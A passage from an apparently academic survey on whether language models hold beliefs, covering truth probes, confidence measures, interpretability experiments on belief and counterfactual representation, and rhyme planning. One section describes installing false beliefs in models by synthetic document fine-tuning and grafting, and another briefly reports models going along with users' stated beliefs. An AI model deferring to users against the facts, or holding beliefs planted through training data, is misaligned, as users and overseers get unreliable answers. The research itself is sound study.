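Under this payment rule, forecasters expect to earn the most when they announce their actual credence. For example, someone with a credence of 0.7 expects 79 cents if they announce 0.7, but only 70 cents if they announce 1.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this method does not work for language models. A model cannot receive the payment, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. They also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, since models only produced text and did not make long-term plans. That is less true of models that now work as agents and use tools to finish long tasks. Because researchers can examine a model's internal states much more easily than a person's, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking in those states for something that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output.

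Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider internal methods too fragile to settle whether models have beliefs, and want research on the question to begin with behaviour. Their starting point differs from Herrmann and Levinstein's, but the two approaches are partly compatible, because Herrmann and Levinstein also require an internal state to affect behaviour before they count it as a belief.

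### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation of truth should meet:

- *Accuracy*: the representation marks mostly true sentences as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts fit together. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also handle combinations of sentences, and give the same verdict on "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup".
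- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or plants.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what to write.

Representations can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better they meet them, the more useful it is to treat them as beliefs.

The accuracy requirement allows for some false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would begin with obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and assume the speaker is mostly right about them. Only then could we identify the speaker's mistakes about harder subjects. The requirement also connects belief to success, because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well.

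Accuracy alone is too weak a test, however. Researchers can score a probe only on sentences whose truth they already know, and these are usually sentences that most people accept or that anyone can check online. A probe might detect one of those properties instead of truth.

Coherence is a useful test because we can apply it without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent set of credences must give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. But coherence is too weak a test on its own, because the sentences that are true in a novel can be as coherent as those that are true in reality.

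To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then find the state that marks "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and shift it towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. Real cases are harder to interpret because a belief's effect on behaviour depends on goals. For example, an honest speaker and a liar both do better with true beliefs but say different things.

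Accuracy corresponds to Harding's condition that a representation carry information, and use appears on both lists. A state that marks sentences as true also meets Harding's third condition, the possibility of misrepresentation, because it can mark a false sentence as true. Coherence and uniformity are not among Harding's conditions. A state can represent a noun as plural without being part of any larger view of the world, whereas a person's belief that Paris is in France bears on many of their other beliefs.

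Of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, uniformity is the least convincing as a requirement for belief itself. They adopt it partly because it makes a representation useful to researchers, and they accept that a model might track truth piecemeal. Such a model would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal representation of truth.

They leave stability over time for later work. On the standard account of rational learning, someone who learns *E* should change their credence in any proposition *A* to

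P₁(A) = P₀(A | E)

where P₀ and P₁ are their credences before and after. A model's beliefs might change during training, when its weights change, or during a conversation, when only its activations do. It is not obvious that the same rule should apply to both.

### How the early truth probes failed

The standards for attributing beliefs to a model came out of a failed attempt to detect them. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. The probes scored well, but the data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and none like "Paris is not the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025). On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing, even when the probes had received some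 training on other negated sentences.

One possible explanation is that the probes had learned to detect whether the words in a sentence usually go together. "Paris", "capital" and "France" go together whether or not the sentence contains "not".

To avoid relying on labelled facts, Collin Burns and colleagues had searched for a direction in the activations that classified statements as true or false coherently. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also fragile. They argued that this was because too many properties besides truth, such as being believed by most Westerners, meet the coherence requirement.

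These results showed that the probes had not found beliefs, but the models might still have had them. Later probes did better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier from 2024 that distinguished unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy, using activations from one layer of Llama-3-8B. The information was easiest to read in the early and middle layers. In later layers it either disappeared or took a form that a linear probe could not read. So when such a model gives a false answer, activations in its earlier layers may still carry the information that the answer is false.

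A probe can be highly accurate without showing what the model believes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests whether a probe's outputs are coherent by placing premises before a sentence and checking how the output for that sentence changes. It argues that if the outputs are incoherent, the probe has not revealed a judgement or a belief.

### Putting the standards to the test

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four standards. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the vectors that pass from layer to layer and on the outputs of individual *attention heads*. Each layer has several heads, which move information between tokens in parallel.

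Large models did well on accuracy, since the probes could separate true sentences from false ones. They also met the standard of use, because shifting their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. When Mendozza and Søgaard trained the probes on varied data, the direction for truth stayed consistent across topics, as uniformity requires. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

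Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it by applying probes to datasets not used to train them, and by using *calibrated* probes. If a probe is calibrated, then, for example, about 70% of the sentences it assigns a probability of 0.7 are true.

Moderate coherence does not rule out belief, because people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. But coherence is the standard that matters most for distinguishing a belief from an isolated state that happens to correlate with truth, and the result on it was the weakest. Uniformity across subjects also depended on the choice of training data. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had earlier found that the direction for truth could differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. A direction that works for many subjects may exist alongside others that work for only a few.

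The study gives good reason to think that some internal states track something close to truth and that models use them. It is harder to tell whether the states track truth or general acceptance. Testing a model on popular misconceptions, where the two differ, may not settle this, because the model may share them. If it does, a state that marks a misconception as true could be a false belief or a correct record of what people think.

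Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold, roughly, that a state is a belief if it plays the right role in the system. Someone who thinks belief also requires consciousness could accept all their results and still reject their conclusion.

### Arguments about belief in chatbots

In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder observes that some people find it almost obvious that chatbots have beliefs, while others consider the idea a category error, like asking what colour a number is.

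Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the first view. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever argue directly from what language models can do. Models answer questions and make suggestions, and in everyday life we treat these abilities as signs of beliefs and desires. When a colleague tells us which train to catch and why, we take her to have beliefs about the trains without first checking that her brain satisfies a theory of representation.

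The argument puts the burden of proof on sceptics, but the everyday practice of attributing beliefs developed among people, whose abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can recommend a train can usually also act on the recommendation, remember it and notice when it is wrong. The encyclopedia system that Dennett and Haugeland imagined could also answer questions, but few people would say it believed what was in the encyclopedia.

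Goldstein and Levinstein start instead from theories of belief. They note that nearly every theory explains belief through some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have the representations. Whether models also have the dispositions depends on whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. Models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that belief and desire make possible, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive.

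They also note why the question matters. If a thing can be harmed simply because it has desires that others can frustrate, then a model with real desires could be harmed. And many worries about AI safety depend on the assumption that AI systems will have goals and beliefs about how to reach them.

Some sceptics argue that models lack beliefs because of how they are trained. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. This argument repeats the redescription fallacy. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that evolution favoured humans for passing on their genes, not for believing truths, yet humans came to track the truth in many areas because it helped them do so. Chalmers answers the related objection that models do not value truth by pointing to posttraining, much as Coelho Mollo and Millière do.

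Others propose asking about a less demanding concept than belief. Eric Schwitzgebel introduced the term "belief\*" for a concept like belief that leaves open whether the believer is conscious. Chalmers similarly speaks of *generalized* propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. On his account, even a thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

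The concept of generalized belief lets researchers predict and explain what a system does without first settling whether it has a mind. But if even a thermostat qualifies, saying that a chatbot has generalized beliefs tells us very little about it. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards are stricter. A thermostat may be accurate and use its reading, but it cannot represent that the temperature is *not* 60 degrees, or that it is 60 degrees and raining.

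Chalmers thinks there are several concepts close to belief and that disputes about which one is really belief are partly verbal. This seems right about some of the disagreement, since two people might agree on every fact about a model's representations and behaviour and differ only on whether to use the word "belief". Other questions are factual, such as whether a model's answers come from a stable state that also guides its actions.

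### Measuring a model's confidence

Chalmers's log includes a credence of 0.8 that a chess move will win. To fill in such a number, researchers could ask the model how confident it is, ask the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, or read the probability it assigns to a particular token.

Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street object that even if language models have credences, these methods may not measure them accurately. If so, researchers could be wrong about many of the credences they attribute to models.

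The probability a model gives a token may not measure its confidence that a claim is true. If a model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 after "The cup is", the remaining 0.4 may belong to words like "on" or "empty", which are compatible with the cup being red. A high probability may also reflect only what a particular writer would say, as with the flat-earth essay mentioned earlier. Researchers can reduce the first problem by comparing only two answers, such as "true" and "false", but this does not solve the second. A model's statement that it is 80% confident could likewise be only a phrase it has learned to use in such conversations.

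### Unstable answers and the colour of bananas

A common reason for denying that chatbots have beliefs is that their answers are unreliable. According to Chalmers, if a model consistently gives the right answer, that suggests a true belief, and if it consistently gives the same wrong answer, that suggests a false one. If its answer depends on the wording of the question, it may have no settled belief. He compares this last case to what Schwitzgebel calls *in-between believing* in people, such as someone who sincerely rejects a prejudice but often acts on it.

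Models vary in how often they fall into the third case. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested how 16 models responded when users expressed beliefs about facts. Larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, tended to go along with the user less. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that further training on code and mathematics improved consistency more than making models larger did, although it also led to more logical failures.

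Unstable answers might come from separate mechanisms inside a model. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". They had expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

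Two groups of attention heads compared the colour directly with the banana. The *concordance heads* became active when the two matched, and the *discordance heads* when they did not. Each group triggered different features in later layers, which led to "Yes" or "No". When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention, perhaps because "Yes" requires several checks to succeed, while one failure is enough for "No".

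The same heads also checked sums. The model accepted 18 + 5 = 23 and rejected 18 + 6 = 23, again without clear signs that it had calculated the sum first.

The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports a more sweeping interpretation. According to the article, Claude uses two unconnected mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, one of the researchers, compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that praises pizza on page 5 and pasta on page 17, where it would be a mistake to ask which food the book really prefers.

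The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. In the banana example, Kamath and colleagues traced how the model checks a colour, not how it recalls one, so they did not show that the two processes have nothing in common. Both might depend on the same features for bananas. People also use different methods to find answers and to check them. As Kamath and colleagues point out, someone can see that 24 × 4 is not 1,023,331 without working out the product. Someone may also recognise an actor's name that they could not recall, and we don't conclude from this that they have no belief about the name.

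If one process could change while the other stayed the same, that would count against a single belief. Chalmers describes an experiment of roughly this kind, in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered the weights of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change also affected related answers, so that the model would advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when later researchers gave it a sentence beginning "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit produced something that functioned as a belief in some inferences but not in others that a person would find just as easy.

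### Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but it is absurd to assert. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained that someone who asserts something implies that they believe it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the speaker implied by asserting the first. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the words aloud.

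Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models understand this connection. They ran 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without written reasoning. The models judged sentences by a speaker called Robin, based on 200 propositions such as "The side gate is closed". Each proposition appeared in a normal sentence, a contradiction and a sentence like Moore's. Overall, the models found Moore's sentences less sensible than the normal ones but more sensible than the contradictions, as people do.

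Paraphrasing the sentences made little difference, so the judgements did not depend on memorised wording. The judgements also changed with what Robin was doing. When she was reading from a worksheet, acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. Acceptance of the normal sentences rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

The next experiment tested whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about what a speaker believes. A listener who hears a sentence *u* can work out the speaker's situation *s* by asking when a speaker would say it:

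L(s | u) ∝ P(s)S(u | s)

Here P(s) is the probability of situation s before anything is said, and S(u | s) is the probability that a speaker in that situation would say *u*. If a model assigns zero probability to anyone saying a sentence in some situation, it should rule that situation out given that sentence.

Zheng and colleagues asked each model two questions about each of 12 situations. In one, Robin has seen inspection results showing that a glass walkway is safe, but she can't bring herself to believe it. When asked what Robin would say, most of the models indicated that she would say the walkway was *not* safe, and would not say "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it." When asked what situation someone who said that sentence might be in, many of the same models included Robin's. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting gave consistent answers across all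 12 situations, and written reasoning made the mismatches more frequent. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

This is evidence that the models' understanding of assertion is less unified than their answers suggest. It is only indirect evidence about whether they have beliefs, because the questions were about Robin. A young child may believe it is raining long before she understands what assertion requires, and an expert on Moore's paradox may describe the requirement correctly and still lie. To test the models' own beliefs, researchers would have to compare what a model asserts with what its internal states and other behaviour suggest it takes to be true.

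### Moving beliefs from one model to another

If beliefs are stored in a model's weights, researchers might be able to add one. They try to do this with *synthetic document fine-tuning*, writing many documents that treat some claim as true and training the model on them. They usually do this after posttraining, when the model is already a chatbot.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that training a model on documents can disturb beliefs unrelated to those documents. They used documents about AI systems with unusual habits, such as promoting themselves. The models came to treat things invented in the documents, including companies, as real. They also became more likely to treat other fictional things as real, which Nutter and colleagues call *reality drift*.

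They propose an alternative called *grafting*. They train an earlier *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved before posttraining, on the same documents. They then record how its weights changed, Δ, and add the change to the finished chatbot's weights:

θ′ = θ + Δ

A model's belief in something was measured by asking it questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". The table gives results for the model Qwen3-14B. The first two rows average over four sets of documents.

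| | Original chatbot | Trained after posttraining | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the things the documents invented | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Gap between belief in real things and in other made-up things | 87 points | 31 points | 70 points |
| Belief that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Belief that the Tyrell Corporation, from *Blade Runner*, is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |

Nutter and colleagues also installed five false claims in the same model. Grafting installed them slightly less strongly than ordinary training (82 versus 93 out of 100) but avoided 73% of the reality drift on made-up things.

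The reality drift is a reason to doubt that ordinary training installs a separate belief, because the training seems partly to have made the model more likely to call anything real. A person who learned that a company she had thought fictional actually exists would not start to wonder whether Harry Potter does too. Grafting reduces the drift but does not remove it.

The transfer is some evidence of stability. Nutter and colleagues applied a change learned before posttraining to checkpoints of OLMo-3 models from several later stages, and grafting kept its advantage at every stage. So a change in the weights can keep much of its effect while other weights change, as we would expect if the weights stored something like a dispositional belief.

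But the results also support Keeling and Street's doubts about measuring credences. Nutter and colleagues trained linear probes for truth on unrelated statements, then applied them to statements about what exists. In Qwen3-14B, the average probability the probes gave to real things existing fell from 76% to 60% after ordinary training, while the probability for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. The probes therefore suggest that the model mainly started to doubt real things, whereas answers to the questions had suggested a large rise in belief in made-up ones. At least one of the two methods is not measuring the model's credences.

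## How imagined, fictional and counterfactual situations are represented

People can represent a situation without believing it is real. Someone who pictures a purple flower on an empty table does not act as if the flower were there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) defines imagining as representing something without aiming to represent things as they actually are.

An imagined flower is a problem for most theories of content because it has never caused anything. When someone imagines a flower on an empty table, no light from it has reached anyone's eye, and the person's internal state carries no information about a flower on the table. It is also harder to say what would count as a mistake, because imagining a flower there is not an error, although believing one is there would be.

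### How a state could represent an imagined flower

The simplest explanation of imagined contents is that they are new combinations of old ones. Someone who has seen purple curtains and yellow flowers has states about purple and states about flowers, and can combine them to imagine purple flowers. Each part gets its content in the ordinary way, from its causes or its history of use. Millière and Buckner describe a similar ability in language, where anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry".

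Recombination works less well for fictional people, whose names do not seem to be combinations of anything. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) discuss the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher's view that a character's name points to a type of person rather than a particular individual, and can suggest a region, a class or a family history. If Gallagher is right, an internal state that represents a character could combine contents such as *young*, *rural* and *ambitious*. Language models are trained on text about many such characters. Roland and So cite a finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

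Recombination also does not always determine which thing someone is imagining. A person could use the same mental picture to imagine Elvis Presley or a very convincing impersonator. Many philosophers think the person's intention determines which of the two is imagined, but Daniel Munro and Margot Strohminger argue that in some cases the picture's causal history does. Their view is easier to apply to a neural network because it doesn't require first showing that the network has intentions.

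Structural theories can explain imagination as the use of a map or model *offline*, meaning without current input from the thing it models. The robot vacuum described earlier could try out a route on its grid before moving, and might then choose a different one. The squares would still stand for patches of floor, because the robot made the grid by exploring the flat. Imagined content can therefore misrepresent what would happen, for example if the grid shows a clear route where the robot would hit a wall.

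A robot that plans in this way must keep the routes it is trying out separate from the one it has taken. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* that people keep imagined contents in a separate store, the *Possible World Box*. The box can hold the same contents as beliefs, in the same internal code, and the same mechanisms draw inferences from both. In an experiment by Alan Leslie, all the cups at a pretend tea party were empty, but after one tipped over, children treated it as empty and the others as full, as they would have with real tea.

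Children who pretend to spill tea at a pretend tea party do not expect the table to be wet. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler calls this separation between what is imagined and what is believed *quarantining*. It sometimes fails, as when someone who has imagined a monster in a closet hesitates to open the door.

Peter Langland-Hassan denies that imagining requires an attitude of its own. He thinks we can imagine that the moon is made of blue cheese by believing that this is possible, and imagine that Harry Potter studies at Hogwarts by believing that the fictional character does.

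If Nichols and Stich's account applied to a neural network, the network would store a cup's colour in the same way whether the cup was real or in a painting, and would separately record which situation the colour belonged to. Researchers can test a network for both the shared way of storing colour and the separate record.

### Swapping belief for reality

Steele and colleagues gave language models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models continue "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". If the text continues only with "The cup is", they usually answer "red". One experiment changes that last answer:

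1. The model reads the text about Anna's cup, followed by "The cup is".
2. In a separate run, it reads a text about someone's belief concerning a different object and colour, for example that Ben believes the bowl is green.
3. The researchers copy a small part of the activations from the second run into the last token of the first. They have already used distributed alignment search to choose which directions to copy.
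4. They check how the model now completes "The cup is".

The model's answer was "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be. It would have been "green" if the copied part carried a colour. The swap worked this way in every test case. Copying from a text about reality had the opposite effect, changing the answer from what someone believed to what was true. The copied part therefore seems to select whose version of events the model uses, without changing the colours in either version. Steele and colleagues call it a *router*.

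The colour itself depends on a different set of directions, called the *value slot*, at the token that supplies the answer. Editing the slot changes the model's answers about reality nearly as much as its answers about Anna's belief. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, directions chosen for their effect on one kind of answer were 87% to 95% as effective on the other. In a related model, a probe at the colour's token identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna or the sentence about reality. So the token carried that information, but outside the directions that controlled the answer.

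The routers for belief and reality are largely separate. Using the wrong one had at most 28% of the right one's effect. Steele and colleagues also removed each router while a model was processing text normally. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router cut correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router cut correct answers about the facts from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions made almost no difference. These results help address the concern that swaps reveal little about how a model normally works.

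The first text stated Anna's belief, so the model only had to look it up. In other texts, such as "Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but did not see it repainted red," the model had to infer the belief. When the researchers changed which event the character had seen, the inferred belief changed in about 99% of cases. Stated beliefs hardly ever changed when the researchers added a sentence about what the character saw. The model nevertheless used much the same value slot for both kinds of belief. Models with 3 billion parameters could not reliably infer beliefs in this way, but models with 7 billion could.

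### Mental spaces and possible worlds

Texts can depart from reality in ways other than describing beliefs. Gilles Fauconnier, a linguist, argued that phrases such as "in the painting", "Anna believes", "yesterday" and "if things were different" all open a *mental space*, a partial description of a situation in which familiar things can have different properties. For example, a painted cup is still linked to the real cup on the table, even if one is green and the other blue.

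Formal semanticists, who study meaning with the tools of logic, analyze counterfactuals, statements about the past and belief reports differently because they support different inferences. On a standard account, "If the lamp were off, the room would be dark" is true if the room is dark in the possible worlds that are most like ours except that the lamp is off. "Yesterday the cup was green" is about an earlier time in the actual world. In a belief report, replacing one description of a thing with another can make a true report false. For example, someone who doesn't know that the cup was a present from an aunt may believe that the cup is green without believing that the aunt's present is green.

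In their other paper, Steele and colleagues asked which of these views better describes what happens inside a language model. Their main evidence is the finding, mentioned earlier, that directions trained on one kind of text, such as a counterfactual, also control answers about other kinds. To measure this transfer, they used the index

T = (c − r) / (w − r)

Here *c* is how often the directions change the answer for a new kind of text, *w* is how often they change it for the original kind, and *r* is how often random directions change it. If *c* were 82%, *w* 100% and *r* 33%, the index would be (0.82 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.73.

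The average index was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance that 0.7 or more would count as a single shared mechanism. All three averages met this threshold, but the lowest of three runs fell slightly below it for Qwen (0.67) and Falcon3 (0.66), so the evidence for a fully shared mechanism is strongest for Pythia. Directions trained on the past also controlled answers about the future 81% to 90% of the time, although no text about the future was used to develop the test.

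Several controls suggest that the router concerns the situation rather than colour or wording. A direction that distinguished reality from a film also worked for properties such as height, wealth and hair. The models' activations still distinguished the situations when the researchers varied the phrasing. Averaging the differences between painting and reality produced a direction no better than a random one, so the swaps needed directions learned by the search.

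The results fit Fauconnier's view better than a version of formal semantics on which each kind of text needs its own machinery. But formal semantics is mainly a theory of when sentences are true, and a model could use the same mechanism for kinds of text with different truth conditions. Some differences also remained within the shared mechanism, with probes transferring better between the past and yesterday than between the past and a painting. Beliefs were no more separate than other kinds of text, but Steele and colleagues did not test whether the models respected the restriction on replacing one description of a thing with another in belief reports.

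A sentence can also open one mental space inside another, as in "Alice used to believe the cup was blue". For such sentences, models reused the value slot but had separate routers for past and present beliefs. Sentences with "might" were an exception. Given a sentence saying that someone believes the cup is red but might believe it is blue, models tended to give the actual colour for both. This matters because "might" introduces a bare possibility, with no painting or story to attach it to, but the sentence is odd enough that people might also hesitate over the answer.

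Another result suggests that the stored colour is not quite like an imagined fact. In the sorting test mentioned earlier, blue and green objects went to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, directions trained to change the reported colour always did so but never changed who received the object, so the model could report a new colour and still sort the object by the old one. If the same representation supplied both the report and the inference, as Nichols and Stich's account suggests, changing it should have changed both. The model may instead process the text again for each purpose. The result was weaker in Falcon3, where the colour directions changed the recipient 49% of the time.

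Jiaxuan Li and colleagues had found in 2023 that when language models followed a counterfactual sentence over their general knowledge, they mostly relied on cues in its wording, which is another reason for caution about counterfactuals. Steele and colleagues' experiments partly address this concern, since the model's activations represent the actual and counterfactual colours separately and the router selects between them. But most of their texts already state both colours, so the experiments mainly test whether the model can retrieve a colour, not whether it can work out what would follow if the lamp were off.

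The experiments mostly used short, artificial sentences about colours. Much larger models, including GPT-4o, also answered questions of this kind correctly for up to eight objects in two situations each, but the researchers could not inspect these models' activations.

This is good evidence that the models record which situation a value belongs to and use that record, but it does not show that they imagine the painted cup. A model that answers "green" might be tracking the ordinary fact that the painting shows a green cup. Langland-Hassan could say that believing this is one way of imagining a green cup. Someone who thinks that imagination requires an attitude distinct from belief would want evidence that the model treats the content differently in other ways, for instance by not acting on it.

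### Looking back to find what a character believes

To infer a character's belief from a story, a model must connect the right character with the right object. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. If neither character can see what the other does, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Carla believes is in the bottle.

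The mechanism works as follows:

1. The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the token "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token. Attention matches them with the labels stored at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink".
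4. The model uses "second drink" to look back once more, and this time retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a *lookback*. It relies on attention, in which the weight that token *i* gives to an earlier token *j* is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ), where qᵢ is a vector computed from token *i* and kⱼ is one computed from token *j*. The weight is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, so copies of the same label at both tokens can produce a large weight from the later token to the earlier one.

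To test this account, the researchers ran the model on a second story, with the characters in a different order and new drinks. The correct answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. They then copied the last token's activations from that run into the original one. When they copied them from layers after 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", although that was not the right answer to either question. The account predicts this, because at those layers the copied activations contain only "first drink", and the model then looks up the first drink in the original story.

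If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses another lookback to retrieve information about Carla when it answers questions about Bob. The researchers could change the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink by editing activations at the sentence about who could see whom. They are less sure what information this lookback retrieves.

These experiments are strong evidence that the model follows a general procedure rather than relying on an association between certain names and drinks. The labels record only order, though, and a model could use the same procedure to remember who sat in which seat. The model's answers also depend in the right way on what Carla could see, which is the better reason to say that it represents her belief. Prakash and colleagues studied only stories that the model answered correctly, 80 per experiment, so their account does not explain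 its mistakes.

### Telling unlikely events from impossible ones

Only some counterfactual situations could happen. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied four kinds of event. Cooling a drink with ice is *probable*, with snow *improbable*, with fire *impossible*, and with yesterday *inconceivable*. An impossible event might happen in a world with different laws of nature, but it is hard to make sense of an inconceivable one at all.

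Probability does not fully capture the distinctions between unlikely, impossible and inconceivable events. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people easily separate impossible events from inconceivable ones, even though they rate the likelihood of both near zero. The probability that a language model gives to a sentence is also a poor guide to whether the event could happen. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found conditions under which every model they tested did worse than chance, tending to assign higher probability to sentences about impossible events, such as a brake giving a car a parking ticket, than to sentences about merely unlikely ones.

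Lepori and colleagues therefore looked at the models' activations. They took pairs of sentences from two categories and averaged the differences between their vectors at the final full stop:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here aᵢ comes from the sentence in the first category and bᵢ from its partner in the second. Given a new pair, the researchers multiplied each sentence's vector by *v* and predicted that the sentence with the larger result belonged to the first category. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this usually worked better than comparing the sentences' probabilities. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), the vectors distinguished even improbable events from impossible ones with about 85% accuracy.

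The impossible sentences used to make the vectors described events that broke physical laws, such as someone baking a cake in a freezer, but the vectors also worked for other kinds of impossibility, including biological cases such as a person about to be born with two wings. As a model trained for longer, it came to distinguish inconceivable events first, then probable from impossible ones, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. The same order appeared from smaller to larger models and from earlier to later layers.

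The activations also reflect disagreement among people. Lepori and colleagues used the three vectors that separate neighbouring categories to fit a simple statistical model to people's judgements, then tested it on events left out of the fitting. The table compares some predictions from the activations of Gemma-2-9B with predictions from its sentence probabilities.

| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
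|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The activations may match people because they carry information about how the world works, which people also know imperfectly, or because they track what people find plausible. Staying awake for five days is either possible or not, whatever proportion of people think so, and there would be no reason to expect a state that represented the biological facts to reproduce people's disagreement. Part of the match also comes from fitting the predictions to human answers.

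The main results show that the activations carry information about possibility. Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to steer a model's text, but this gives only preliminary evidence that models use that information. Moreover, classifying an event as impossible requires less than representing a world in which it happens. For example, a person can tell that fire won't cool a drink without picturing anyone trying it.

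### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model may also represent something it has not yet done. In an example from Anthropic, Claude continued a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that Claude would write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

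*What's the plan?* (2026) separates two stages in how a model plans a rhyme. In forward planning, a representation of the intended rhyme appears at the end of the first line. In backward planning, the model uses this representation to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme. The second stage distinguishes a plan from an association between "grab it" and "rabbit". The study tested 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on rhymes and on questions with an intended answer, and found evidence of planning in activations across this range.

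Planned rhymes are good evidence that a model represents a possible continuation and uses it to guide what it writes. The model learned to plan through training, but the plan is more than a learned response, because the active feature stands for a particular word and changing the feature changes the whole line. The feature represents a word the model might write, such as "rabbit", and need not represent a rabbit or a situation with a rabbit in it.

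### Plans in game-playing networks

Chess gives a network more opportunity to represent situations that never happen, because a player must consider moves that neither side will make. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a strong chess network looks ahead, even though it chooses its move without a program that searches through continuations. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended this work to longer move sequences and alternative moves.

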